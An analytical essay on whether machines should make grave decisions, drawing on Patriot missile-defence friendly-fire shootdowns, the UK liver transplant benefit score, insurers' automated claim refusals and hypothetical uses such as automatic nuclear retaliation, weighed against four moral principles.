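Fair risk fits best. It predicts that people will accept speeds, gaps and braking rules that make everyone safer, and will object to a rule that endangers careful motorcyclists to make other people safer. The Commission's defence of general rules is almost a statement of this view. But fair risk doesn't explain everything the Commission forbids. The Commission bans rules that favour the young, though such a rule might lengthen nearly everyone's life, since people are young before they are old. Only those already old when it began would clearly lose. The Commission also condemns killing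 one person to save five, even under a rule that the victim once had reason to accept.

These bans seem to need a second principle, which protects a person once a machine has singled her out. This principle is close to the dignity argument against autonomous weapons. A passenger who accepts it would have to refuse a taxi that chose whom to hit by age or helmet use. She could consistently ride in a taxi that only keeps its distance and brakes, while objecting to a weapon that singles someone out whenever it attacks a person.

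## Missile defences that fire without a human decision

A Patriot battery, which the US Army uses against missiles and aircraft, can select a target and fire without anyone approving the shot. That makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but its usual target is a missile with nobody inside. Someone who objects to machines killing people on purpose can accept a battery that fires automatically at missiles, but seems bound to object when it does so at a crewed bomber.

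### From radar to interception

A radar scans the sky and tracks the objects it detects. A computer estimates what each object is from its flight path and other characteristics, and can predict where a missile will land. The system also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, a procedure known as *identification friend or foe* (IFF). According to MIT Technology Review, the computer's estimates appear as icons on a screen, and each interceptor carries its own radar so that it can adjust its course in flight.

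*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes for the Patriot missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the battery doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the computer does.

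The automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive quickly. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must then reach it. Warships can have even less time. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the reach of a Phalanx gun, in five seconds. In that time, an operator might just manage to approve a single shot, but not to judge several missiles arriving together.

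Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Its designers could tolerate a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks that experience led the Army to trust it far too much.

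### Two shootdowns in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The aircraft didn't answer the IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, so the crew launched an interceptor in self-defence.

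The British inquiry found a chain of faults, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and an aircraft descending to land could meet those criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF channel that all coalition aircraft used, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

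The crew made the final decision to fire, although the computer's classification of the Tornado had largely determined it. They had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry found that they followed their rules of engagement. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

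Commanders responded by adding a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar found a US Navy F/A-18 where the false track had placed the missile, and the interceptor hit the jet, killing the pilot.

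The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. This explanation puts more of the error on people. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. In both accounts, people believed there was a missile when there wasn't, but only Hawley says the launch followed from an order that nobody meant as permission to fire.

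An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The case resembles a responsibility gap, but it also supports Simpson and Müller's view that those who deploy a machine carelessly are to blame for what it does. Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army still reduced its crews' training and experience after the Gulf War.

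The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none of the nine killed anyone. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that period, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights. But Patriot faced so few missiles that the two shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate system can raise about as many false alarms as real ones.

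People can also die when a missile defence does not fire. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even to defend themselves. By luck, no more missiles came, but Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile.

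### When people make the decision

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 seven minutes after it took off for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the launch after the crew identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly shown it climbing.

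The crew in Kuwait believed a computer that was wrong, while the crew of the Vincennes misread a correct altitude under pressure. The Vincennes crew's error doesn't mean the Navy should have let Aegis fire by itself, because an automatic mode would also have relied on the crew's mistaken identification of the aircraft. In 2003 the crew of an American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery they took for an enemy one. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a similar error in December 2024, when an American cruiser identified a Navy jet as a cruise missile. These cases are too few to show whether people or machines make more of these mistakes.

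Putting a person in charge of an automatic system may not help much either. Hawley argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene. A general told his staff the job was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley expects drivers to have the same difficulty when they suddenly have to take over from a self-driving car. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

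If so, Dombrovszki is too quick to leave supervised systems out of his argument. A supervisor who can't realistically intervene makes little difference, so Patriot's record is some of the best available evidence about the unsupervised weapons he has in mind, which he says armies have not yet developed.

### Nobody aboard, or a crew

The objection to intentional killing doesn't apply to the deaths in 2003, because the crew who shot down the Tornado were trying to destroy a missile. If they had been right about the target, nobody would have died. Morally, the airmen's deaths are more like deaths in a car crash than the deaths of soldiers targeted by a drone.

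Even automatic fire at an enemy bomber, which looks like a clearer case of intentional killing, is open to dispute. If the crew parachute out just before the interceptor hits, the defence has still succeeded, which suggests that the defenders intended to destroy the aircraft, not to kill the crew. The law of war also forbids shooting airmen who have bailed out of an aircraft in distress. Many people will find this distinction too convenient, because destroying an aircraft in flight usually kills whoever is inside. But a critic who counts the crew's deaths as intended should say the same of the deaths of tank crews and sailors.

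If 20 bombers approached a city faster than a crew could approve each shot, a strict rule against machines choosing whom to kill would let some of them through. Aircraft are usually slower than ballistic missiles, so a practical compromise is to require approval for aircraft and allow automatic fire at missiles. Hawley's early work on Patriot supports this compromise, since it suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against conventional air threats. But the compromise depends on the computer to tell aircraft from missiles, and the Tornado's crew died because the computer mistook their aircraft for a missile.

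### Where the rules draw the line

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review of most autonomous weapons but usually exempts supervised missile defences. This exemption resembles the moral principle that a machine may choose targets if the targets are objects, people are in danger, and a human would be too slow.

The details fit that principle less well. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which have nobody aboard to save, and it doesn't require the attacks on those vehicles to be time-critical. The targets must be "materiel", but the directive relies on a separate military dictionary to define that word, and the exemption doesn't distinguish between an empty drone and an aircraft with a crew. The directive doesn't apply to mines, although a mine can kill whoever steps on it.

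The exemption also has a limited effect. An exempt system skips the senior review, but the directive still requires testing, compliance with the law of war and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that isn't exempt can still go ahead with the right approvals. The directive therefore sets how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Applying less scrutiny to familiar defensive systems makes administrative sense, but it does little to support the claim that missile defence is morally different.

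The directive's requirement for human judgement also leaves much open. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it doesn't make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who determines it. Hawley similarly complains that officials confidently claim to meet an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences, even when that control amounts to little more than having someone sitting at the controls.

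The ICRC's 2021 proposals would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. They would also restrict where and for how long other autonomous weapons operate, and allow them only where civilians aren't present. That last condition could be difficult to meet for a missile defence near an airport or a warship beneath an airline route. But it addresses a danger that limiting targets to objects doesn't remove, because a missile defence can mistake an airliner for a missile.

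International law has not settled the matter, and the UN's draft definition could still exclude some types of system. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and gave their experts two years to write them. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported that the governments left open whether the rules would be binding.

The American exemption may change sooner. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Senator Gallego has asked how the revision would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American forces, according to his office. In 2003 that risk came from a defensive weapon aimed at objects, a type of weapon that gets the lightest review.

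### What surveys leave out

None of the surveys described earlier separates attack from defence, or people from objects, clearly enough to show what the public thinks of missile defence. Horowitz and colleagues found more support for automated cyber defence than for autonomous weapons, but stopping a cyber attack need not involve shooting at anything. They also cite a 2018 survey in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. This may reflect a wish to keep up with rivals more than a preference for defence. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system, but its targets were "enemy units", which could have people in them.

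A better survey would ask the same people about four machines: one that shoots down missiles, one that shoots down crewed bombers, a drone that destroys unattended radars, and a drone that kills soldiers. People who accepted only the machines that destroy missiles and radars would be objecting to machines that kill. If they accepted only the two that shoot down missiles and bombers, defence would matter more to them than whether anyone is inside the target. The survey could also ask about human operators doing each job, since some people may dislike an attack even when a human carries it out.

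### Larger attacks and Golden Dome

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also expected missiles and aircraft to attack at the same time in later wars, which would leave operators less time to use that control. Hawley, despite his criticisms, accepts that a saturation attack could overwhelm people who try to approve each shot. He thinks crews can also trust a system too little and interfere with it.

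Plans for Golden Dome, the American national missile defence that President Trump ordered in 2025, include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so there is a strong case for letting software fire. But the 2023 exemption for urgent attacks covers "local defense", and destroying a missile over the country that launched it is hard to describe that way. Such a system would probably need the full senior review unless a person selected each target or the new rules widened the exemption.

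Intercepting a missile early can also shift the danger to other people. If the missile is hit during its ascent, its warhead may fall short of the target, perhaps on a country that has no part in the war. The people there never agreed to this risk and may get no protection in return. Their complaint is about who bears the risk, so it would still apply if an officer approved the shot.

### Four answers to an incoming missile

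Someone who thinks machines should never decide who lives or dies has reason to object even when the target is unmanned. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where rockets will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. If interceptors ran short, the choice of which rockets to stop would determine which neighbourhood got hit. But refusing all automatic fire would mean letting some missiles through because nobody could approve the shots in time. A defender of this view might reply that stopping a missile is like inflating an airbag, since nobody disputes that it should happen. That is plausible for a lone missile over an empty sea, but less so for Kuwait in 2003, where the question was whether the object was a missile.

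On the view that intentional killing is special, automatic fire is acceptable against missiles but objectionable against bombers. Many people talk about these weapons this way, but the objection to intentional killing does not cover the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18, which were serious failures of an automated weapon. It also implies that a machine that saves a city from a bomber is worse, in one respect, than a machine that kills two friendly airmen by mistake.

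The shootdowns support Dombrovszki's charge of a double standard. Misidentification, too much trust in software and confusion about blame are the standard objections to autonomous weapons, and all three arose in a system that armies kept using. A critic can answer that a person usually has time to decide whether to attack soldiers, but often has too little time to decide whether to shoot down a missile. But a principle that machines may fire only when no human could decide in time would also permit an automatic gun that shoots soldiers as they storm a base. Anyone who objects to that gun needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that its targets are people.

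Fair risk explains well why coalition pilots might accept Patriot. It protected bases like the one the Tornado was returning to, and the chance of a mistaken shootdown on any one flight was small. The MIT lecture makes a similar comparison, in which failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths and hitting a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten. But an airliner can hold hundreds of people, and the passengers of Flight 655 got no benefit from the ship that killed them. A bomber's crew doesn't benefit from the defences of the city they are attacking either. Fair risk can justify shooting them down only if we add the idea of liability, much as the German court did for a plane carrying only attackers.

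## Medical systems that decide who is treated

Unlike a bomber's crew, patients waiting for a liver stand to gain from the system that may pass them over, and nobody intends their deaths. People who object only to machines that kill on purpose, or that impose risks on those who don't stand to benefit, should therefore have little objection to software that ranks patients. Whether they do object may depend on how much of the decision the software makes.

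### A formula, a prediction and an offer

The simplest systems apply a fixed formula. The MELD score (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) estimates how soon a patient will die without a transplant. The original version used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores about 23. Patients with higher scores are in greater danger and are offered livers first. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports that transplant units around the world have ranked patients by MELD since the early 2000s. The United States now uses a version with more inputs, but anyone can still check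 a score with a calculator.

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, introduced in 2018, predicts how much a patient would gain from a particular liver. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation, runs the scheme. The score is the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor, according to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The model is an ordinary statistical regression fitted to the records of earlier patients, but Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call it AI in the sense that it is too complex for doctors or patients to work through mentally.

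A score from a simple formula can decide who is treated or only inform that decision, depending on the rules for using it. In the UK, most livers from brain-dead adults go to a national list once the most urgent patients and some special groups have been considered. A computer picks one of two parts of that list at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the part for patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom it ranks by benefit score. Otherwise it picks the part for patients with rarer problems, such as unbearable itching, whom it ranks by waiting time. Staff then offer the liver to the patient at the top, whose hospital has 45 minutes to reply.

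The surgeon can overrule the computer by refusing the liver for the patient it selected, but can't accept the liver for a different patient. If the donor died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to a hospital whose doctors choose the recipient themselves.

### Two patients and one liver

Suppose Anna, who is 30, and Brian, who is 62, have the same blood test results, and a donor liver becomes available that would suit either of them.

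| | Anna | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| MELD score | 23 | 23 |
| Years she or he can expect to live, out of the next five, without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| The same with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Gain within five years | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 27 | 12 |

MELD gives Anna and Brian the same score. A score that counts the benefit over five years ranks Brian first, because Anna is more likely to survive for a while without a transplant, while one that counted the benefit over whole lifetimes would rank Anna first. All three calculations can be accurate, so better predictions wouldn't settle which to use.

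The designers seem to have chosen five years because data for that period were readily available and longer records weren't. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would understate what younger people gain. Narayanan and colleagues add that most groups of patients can expect to live about four and a half of the first five years after a transplant. Expected survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking, and the score, which is meant to measure benefit, mostly measures how soon people would die without a new liver.

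In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had found out by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues write that her liver doctors barely understood the score and couldn't override it, and that she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

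In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for a review of the age weighting. Their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), quotes a modelling study which found that the score could rank older patients who were too well to qualify for the list above many severely ill younger ones. It also quotes a patient who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, and who said, "I wasn’t living; I was existing." The score counts only survival, so it gives no weight to patients' quality of life while they wait.

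It is less clear how much more the young would gain in practice. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants, and estimates the gain at 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49 and 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69. But its method also stops counting at a cut-off, though a later one, so it leaves out some of the years a 25-year-old might gain.

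Early results support the scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, and survival after transplants didn't worsen. The longer record is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, according to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The scheme also replaced regional sharing with a national list, which may account for some of the fall in deaths regardless of the formula used.

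A draft official review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted factor, let patients appeal, and let them calculate their own scores, according to *NLOS*, the September 2025 response from the charity PSC Support. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow.

Most of the complaint is about the rule rather than its automation. If a committee of doctors had counted only five years of benefit, it would have passed over the same young patients, who would have been just as entitled to object. But automation probably made it harder to make exceptions to the rule. Hospitals allocate some livers themselves, and PSC Support calls these a lifeline for some of its members because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The software also hid a mistake that a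 doctor might have noticed. It predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, so for about three years cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score. NHSBT corrected this in 2022.

### Whether people accept it

In an online survey, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues gave 172 British adults short explanations of AI and several areas of medicine, then asked how acceptable AI was in each. AI in medicine in general was acceptable to 84.3%, and AI in liver allocation to 69.2%. Only 10.5% said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped allocate them, though people would die if donations actually fell by that much.

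These results look far more favourable to AI than Bigman and Gray's, whose participants preferred a doctor to a computer for deciding on surgery, but the questions differed. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues left out any comparison with a human to avoid skewing the answers against AI. They also asked about "the use of AI", which could mean a system that only advises a committee.

Participants apparently wanted people to make the final decision, since 87.2% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override AI in liver allocation. The UK scheme doesn't meet that wish very well, because a surgeon who turns down a liver for one patient can't redirect it to another.

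In the survey, 61.6% of respondents agreed that AI would lead to the "dehumanisation of healthcare". Because the same people answered all the questions, at least 30.8% must have agreed with this and still found AI in liver allocation acceptable. They seem to treat dehumanisation as a drawback that other considerations can outweigh, whereas supporters of the dignity argument against autonomous weapons usually treat it as decisive. Dehumanisation was still the concern most strongly linked to finding AI unacceptable, among those the survey measured.

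Participants divided 100 points among the qualities a decision-maker should have, giving the most to accuracy and the fewest to empathy. Eggert's view that grave decisions need someone who cares about getting them right would lead us to expect the reverse, unless people think the purpose of caring is to make decisions more accurate.

In another part of the survey, half the participants said which facts about a patient should affect priority when a committee decides, and the other half said which should when an AI decides. The two groups gave almost the same answers. Most participants wanted to give priority to younger patients and to those who would gain more years of life, so they would probably object to the effects of the UK score whether a committee or an AI applied it.

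People care about what a prediction is based on. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) describe two patients who are each twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because of an unfavourable immune system and the other because they are likely to stop taking the necessary drugs. In a survey of 172 British adults, 91.9% accepted lower priority for a patient for the first kind of reason and 69.8% for the second, with different people judging each. The expected loss is the same, so about a fifth of people seem to think that a forecast of someone's conduct is a worse reason for passing them over, which also denies them the chance to prove the forecast wrong.

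Both surveys are small, and their participants had probably never thought about the subject. The surveys are reasonable evidence that people aren't flatly opposed to machines allocating medical care, but weak evidence of how many would accept a particular system after hearing from someone like Meredith.

### Refusing a bed and removing a ventilator

A patient who never reaches the top of the transplant list dies of liver disease, so the hospital seems to allow the death rather than cause it. Defenders of medical software could say that this separates it from a weapon. That argument is harder to apply in intensive care, where saving one patient may mean taking a ventilator away from another.

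New York State's 2015 guidelines for a severe flu pandemic tell hospitals to score each patient's organ function, repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours, and withdraw the ventilator from someone who is doing badly if another patient has a better chance. A triage officer or committee makes the decision, rather than the patient's own doctor. Germany, by contrast, passed a law in 2022 that forbade doctors to withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another who was more likely to survive. The Federal Constitutional Court struck that law down in 2025, ruling that the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

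The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that withdrawing aid can count as letting someone die if the person who withdraws it was also providing it and would have to keep doing so. On that view, a hospital that reassigns its own ventilator lets the first patient die, whereas a stranger who unplugs it kills the patient. Software that orders the reassignment on the hospital's behalf would presumably be in the hospital's position, because it would be acting for the provider of the aid, just as a nurse would.

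Suppose one program assigns ventilators as they become free, while another reassesses every patient each morning and orders staff to disconnect the one with the lowest score. Most people would find the second program more disturbing. But they would probably also find a doctor who disconnected patients this way more disturbing than one who only assigned free ventilators. Evidence that the distinction between doing and allowing matters especially for machines would have to show that people object more to replacing the doctor with a program when the task is disconnecting patients than when it is assigning free ventilators. The liver surveys can't show this, because they concern only patients who miss out. They do show that people want a human override even in those cases.

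Transplant rules provide a small piece of evidence that the line between not giving a treatment and taking it back matters. In the UK, a computer ranks patients for livers without anyone's approval. But if a desperately ill patient joins the list after another patient has been told that a liver is coming, NHSBT says nobody should withdraw that offer unless both patients' surgeons agree. This rule also has a practical reason, because the surgeons know whether the first patient is already being prepared for the operation.

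### Insurers that refuse to pay

American disputes about health insurance have produced much firmer demands for a human decision. A program called nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also say that very few patients appealed, but that those who did won more than 90% of the time. Even if that figure is right, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.

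In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed the estates to pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge didn't rule on whether the allegations were true.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows software to help process requests for treatment but not to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do that. Texas passed a similar ban in 2025. Nebraska's law is looser and prohibits only refusals based solely on AI. Arizona's, which applies from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity. State laws like these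 mostly don't apply to the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, but federal rules already require a health professional to review refusals there.

California law forbids insurers to let software refuse a scan, whereas the Pentagon's directive allows a machine to select and attack a person if senior officials have approved the weapon. Insurers do not intend patients to die, so laws like California's would be hard to explain if only intentional killing required a human decision.

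### Profit, mistakes or principle

Lawmakers may have required a doctor for each refusal because doctors are expensive and would slow refusals down, not because they object to machines as such. An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, and software lets it refuse many claims cheaply. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of the process.

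The wording of the laws mostly supports this explanation. California lets insurers use software to approve treatment and restricts its use only for refusals, which profit the insurer. The law also requires insurers' tools to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, to guard against mistakes. The states that passed these laws still let a formula rank residents for liver transplants. If they believed that machines must never make grave medical decisions, they would have restricted that formula first, because a low rank can be far more dangerous than a refused claim.

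Concerns about profit and mistakes don't fully explain California's law, though. If lawmakers had wanted only to reduce mistakes, they would have exempted tools that make fewer of them than doctors do, but the law has no such exemption. Lawmakers concerned only about profit would have been at least as worried about doctors on the insurer's payroll. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. If the report is accurate, requiring a doctor's signature gave those patients very little protection, yet lawmakers still chose to require a doctor.

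They may have wanted a person who could lose their licence, who could be asked for reasons and who might be persuaded. Meredith wanted much the same. Biały and colleagues found that people's views of AI also vary with whether they associate its use with care or with control. An insurer's check on whether a patient really needs a nursing home is closer to control, even though the subject is medicine.

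### Which view fits medicine

A double standard against weapons would lead people to overlook faults in a hospital system that they condemn in a drone. That happened for a while with the UK score, which stayed in use despite an absurd error about cancer. A similar error in a weapon would have given campaigners a strong argument. But once patients learned how the score worked, they complained that it was opaque, made mistakes and left them with no one to appeal to, which are familiar complaints about autonomous weapons. The earlier leniency seems to have come partly from people not knowing that a machine was involved.

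If people refused to let machines make such decisions in any field, they would reject the ranking itself. Most of the British participants did not reject it, and neither did the patient groups, who asked for a better score and a way to challenge it. The milder principle that people must be able to set aside a machine's answer fits much better with the demand for a committee override, the proposed appeals and the American laws.

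People who think intentional killing is special can accept all of this software and support the insurance laws for other reasons. But their principle gives us no reason to expect a demand for human involvement in medicine, so it can't fully explain why people want it.

Fair risk again explains the most about these objections. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will need a liver at 30 or at 62 has reason to want a rule that saves many lives, and reason to object if its cut-off was chosen only because longer records were hard to get. An insurer's refusals are harder to justify to her, because the company keeps the money while she bears the risk. But a well-designed score could meet the standard of fair risk even if nobody could challenge its results. Patients also want an explanation and a person with the power to change the decision, even when nobody is trying to harm them.

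## What each view implies for giving other grave decisions to AI

People could demand a right of appeal to a human being, as the British liver patients did, for many decisions that have nothing to do with weapons or hospitals. Each of the four views implies a rule for those decisions:

- The performance rule follows from the charge of a double standard. An AI may make a decision if it does so at least as well as the people it would replace, whatever the field. Dombrovszki's argument also allows people to refuse every such machine, but MacIntosh draws this more permissive conclusion.
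- The refusal rule forbids an AI to settle who lives or dies in any field. A milder version lets it apply a rule that people chose, understand and can set aside.
- The killing rule forbids an AI to choose the people whom someone sets out to kill.
- The fair-risk rule lets an AI decide if everyone exposed to its mistakes had reason to accept the arrangement beforehand, for example because it made them safer.

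### Four decisions

Suppose a government considers letting an AI make four decisions: whether to launch nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, what prison sentences to impose, who gets the first doses of a scarce vaccine, and which districts lose power in an emergency. When power stations can't meet demand, the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, the remaining stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can fail. Cutting off a district prevents this, but the district may contain a hospital.

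| Decision | Performance rule | Refusal rule | Killing rule | Fair-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch nuclear weapons | No, because nobody can test it properly | No | No for a city; perhaps yes for a missile silo | Probably no |
| Cut power to the district | Yes, if it does better than operators | No; the milder version allows it if operators have time to step in | Yes | Yes, if the hospital gets extra protection |
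| Sentence an offender | Depends on what counts as a good sentence | Covers only death sentences, but the reasons behind it go further | Yes, except for death sentences | Perhaps, with a right of appeal |
| Distribute a vaccine | Yes, if it achieves more of what people want | No; the milder version allows it if people chose the priorities and can make exceptions | Yes | Yes, if the priorities improve everyone's prospects |

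The rules give the most similar answers about nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. The performance rule forbids letting an AI decide to launch them only because there is no adequate record to judge the AI by. The AI might do well in a million simulated attacks, but the people who designed the simulations had to guess what an attack would look like.

The killing rule covers an attack meant to kill a city's inhabitants. It is less clear whether it covers an attack on missile silos. Fallout might kill a million people, but their deaths would be a side effect, because the attack would still succeed if everyone nearby escaped.

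Fair risk could even support an automatic nuclear launch. Suppose a country faces a 5 in 1,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that would destroy both it and its enemy. Automatic retaliation might deter the enemy enough to cut this chance to 1 in 1,000, while adding a 2 in 1,000 chance of an equally destructive launch by mistake. The total risk would fall to 3 in 1,000, making people in both countries safer. Frick's decomposition test still counts against automatic retaliation, because when the system launches, nobody can justify the launch to the people in the target city as a good bet for them.

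The refusal rule is hardest to defend for the power grid. If a large power station fails, operators may have only seconds to act, and automatic switches already disconnect some districts to protect the rest of the grid. Forbidding these disconnections could leave every hospital without power. Fair risk allows them, but patients on ventilators would have a complaint like that of the cyclists about self-driving cars, because a power cut puts these patients at greater risk than their neighbours. Giving them backup generators would resolve much of this complaint.

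Whether a rule extends to sentencing depends on the reason behind it. Prison isn't death, but Eggert's argument about moral receptiveness may still apply, and people in the parole study objected strongly to a computer. The killing rule has a similar difficulty. A court means to make the offender worse off, whereas a grid operator doesn't mean to harm patients. If autonomous weapons are wrong because they single someone out for deliberate harm, that reason seems to apply to a 20-year sentence too.

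The performance rule requires a standard for judging criminal sentences. Researchers can count how many offenders commit another crime, but they can't determine by counting whether four years is a fair punishment for burglary.

### What a ban on intentional killing leaves out

A ban limited to intentional killing would still allow an AI to cut off power, decide who gets vaccines and send people to prison. The AI could also open a dam's gates to save the dam, even if the water would flood a town below. The ban would not cover most decisions that could cause a catastrophe, because their purpose doesn't require anyone to die.

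The ban has gaps even in nuclear war. It doesn't cover an AI that wrongly tells a president that missiles are on their way, because the president still chooses whom to kill, based on the false report.

Supporters can reply that they want to stop one particular wrong and that other dangers need other rules. But those rules may attract less public support. Jungherr and colleagues found that unease about military AI centred on machines that use lethal force by themselves.

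### As AI becomes more capable

People may object to giving a decision to AI because it lacks an ability the decision requires (a *capability-based* objection) or because it has no right to make the decision, however well it would do so (a *standing-based* objection). Standing matters for people too. For example, a wise stranger who announces the right sentence in a courtroom hasn't sentenced anyone, because nobody appointed her as a judge.

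Objections based on what AI cannot do could stop applying as AI improves, and the performance rule includes only objections of this kind. Purves and colleagues' objection would no longer apply to an AI that became an excellent moral agent, and Skerker and colleagues' argument would lose its basis if a machine could have duties. It may be hard to tell whether an AI has met either condition, though, because even if it explained a moral dilemma perfectly, people could still disagree about whether it understood or cared.

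Objections that an AI lacks the standing to make a decision would still apply however much the AI improved. The dignity argument is one of them if it requires the decision-maker to be human, and not just to understand what a life is worth. A parliament could try to give an AI standing by appointing it as a judge. That would answer the objection that nobody authorised the AI, but not the objection that citizens may be judged only by other people.

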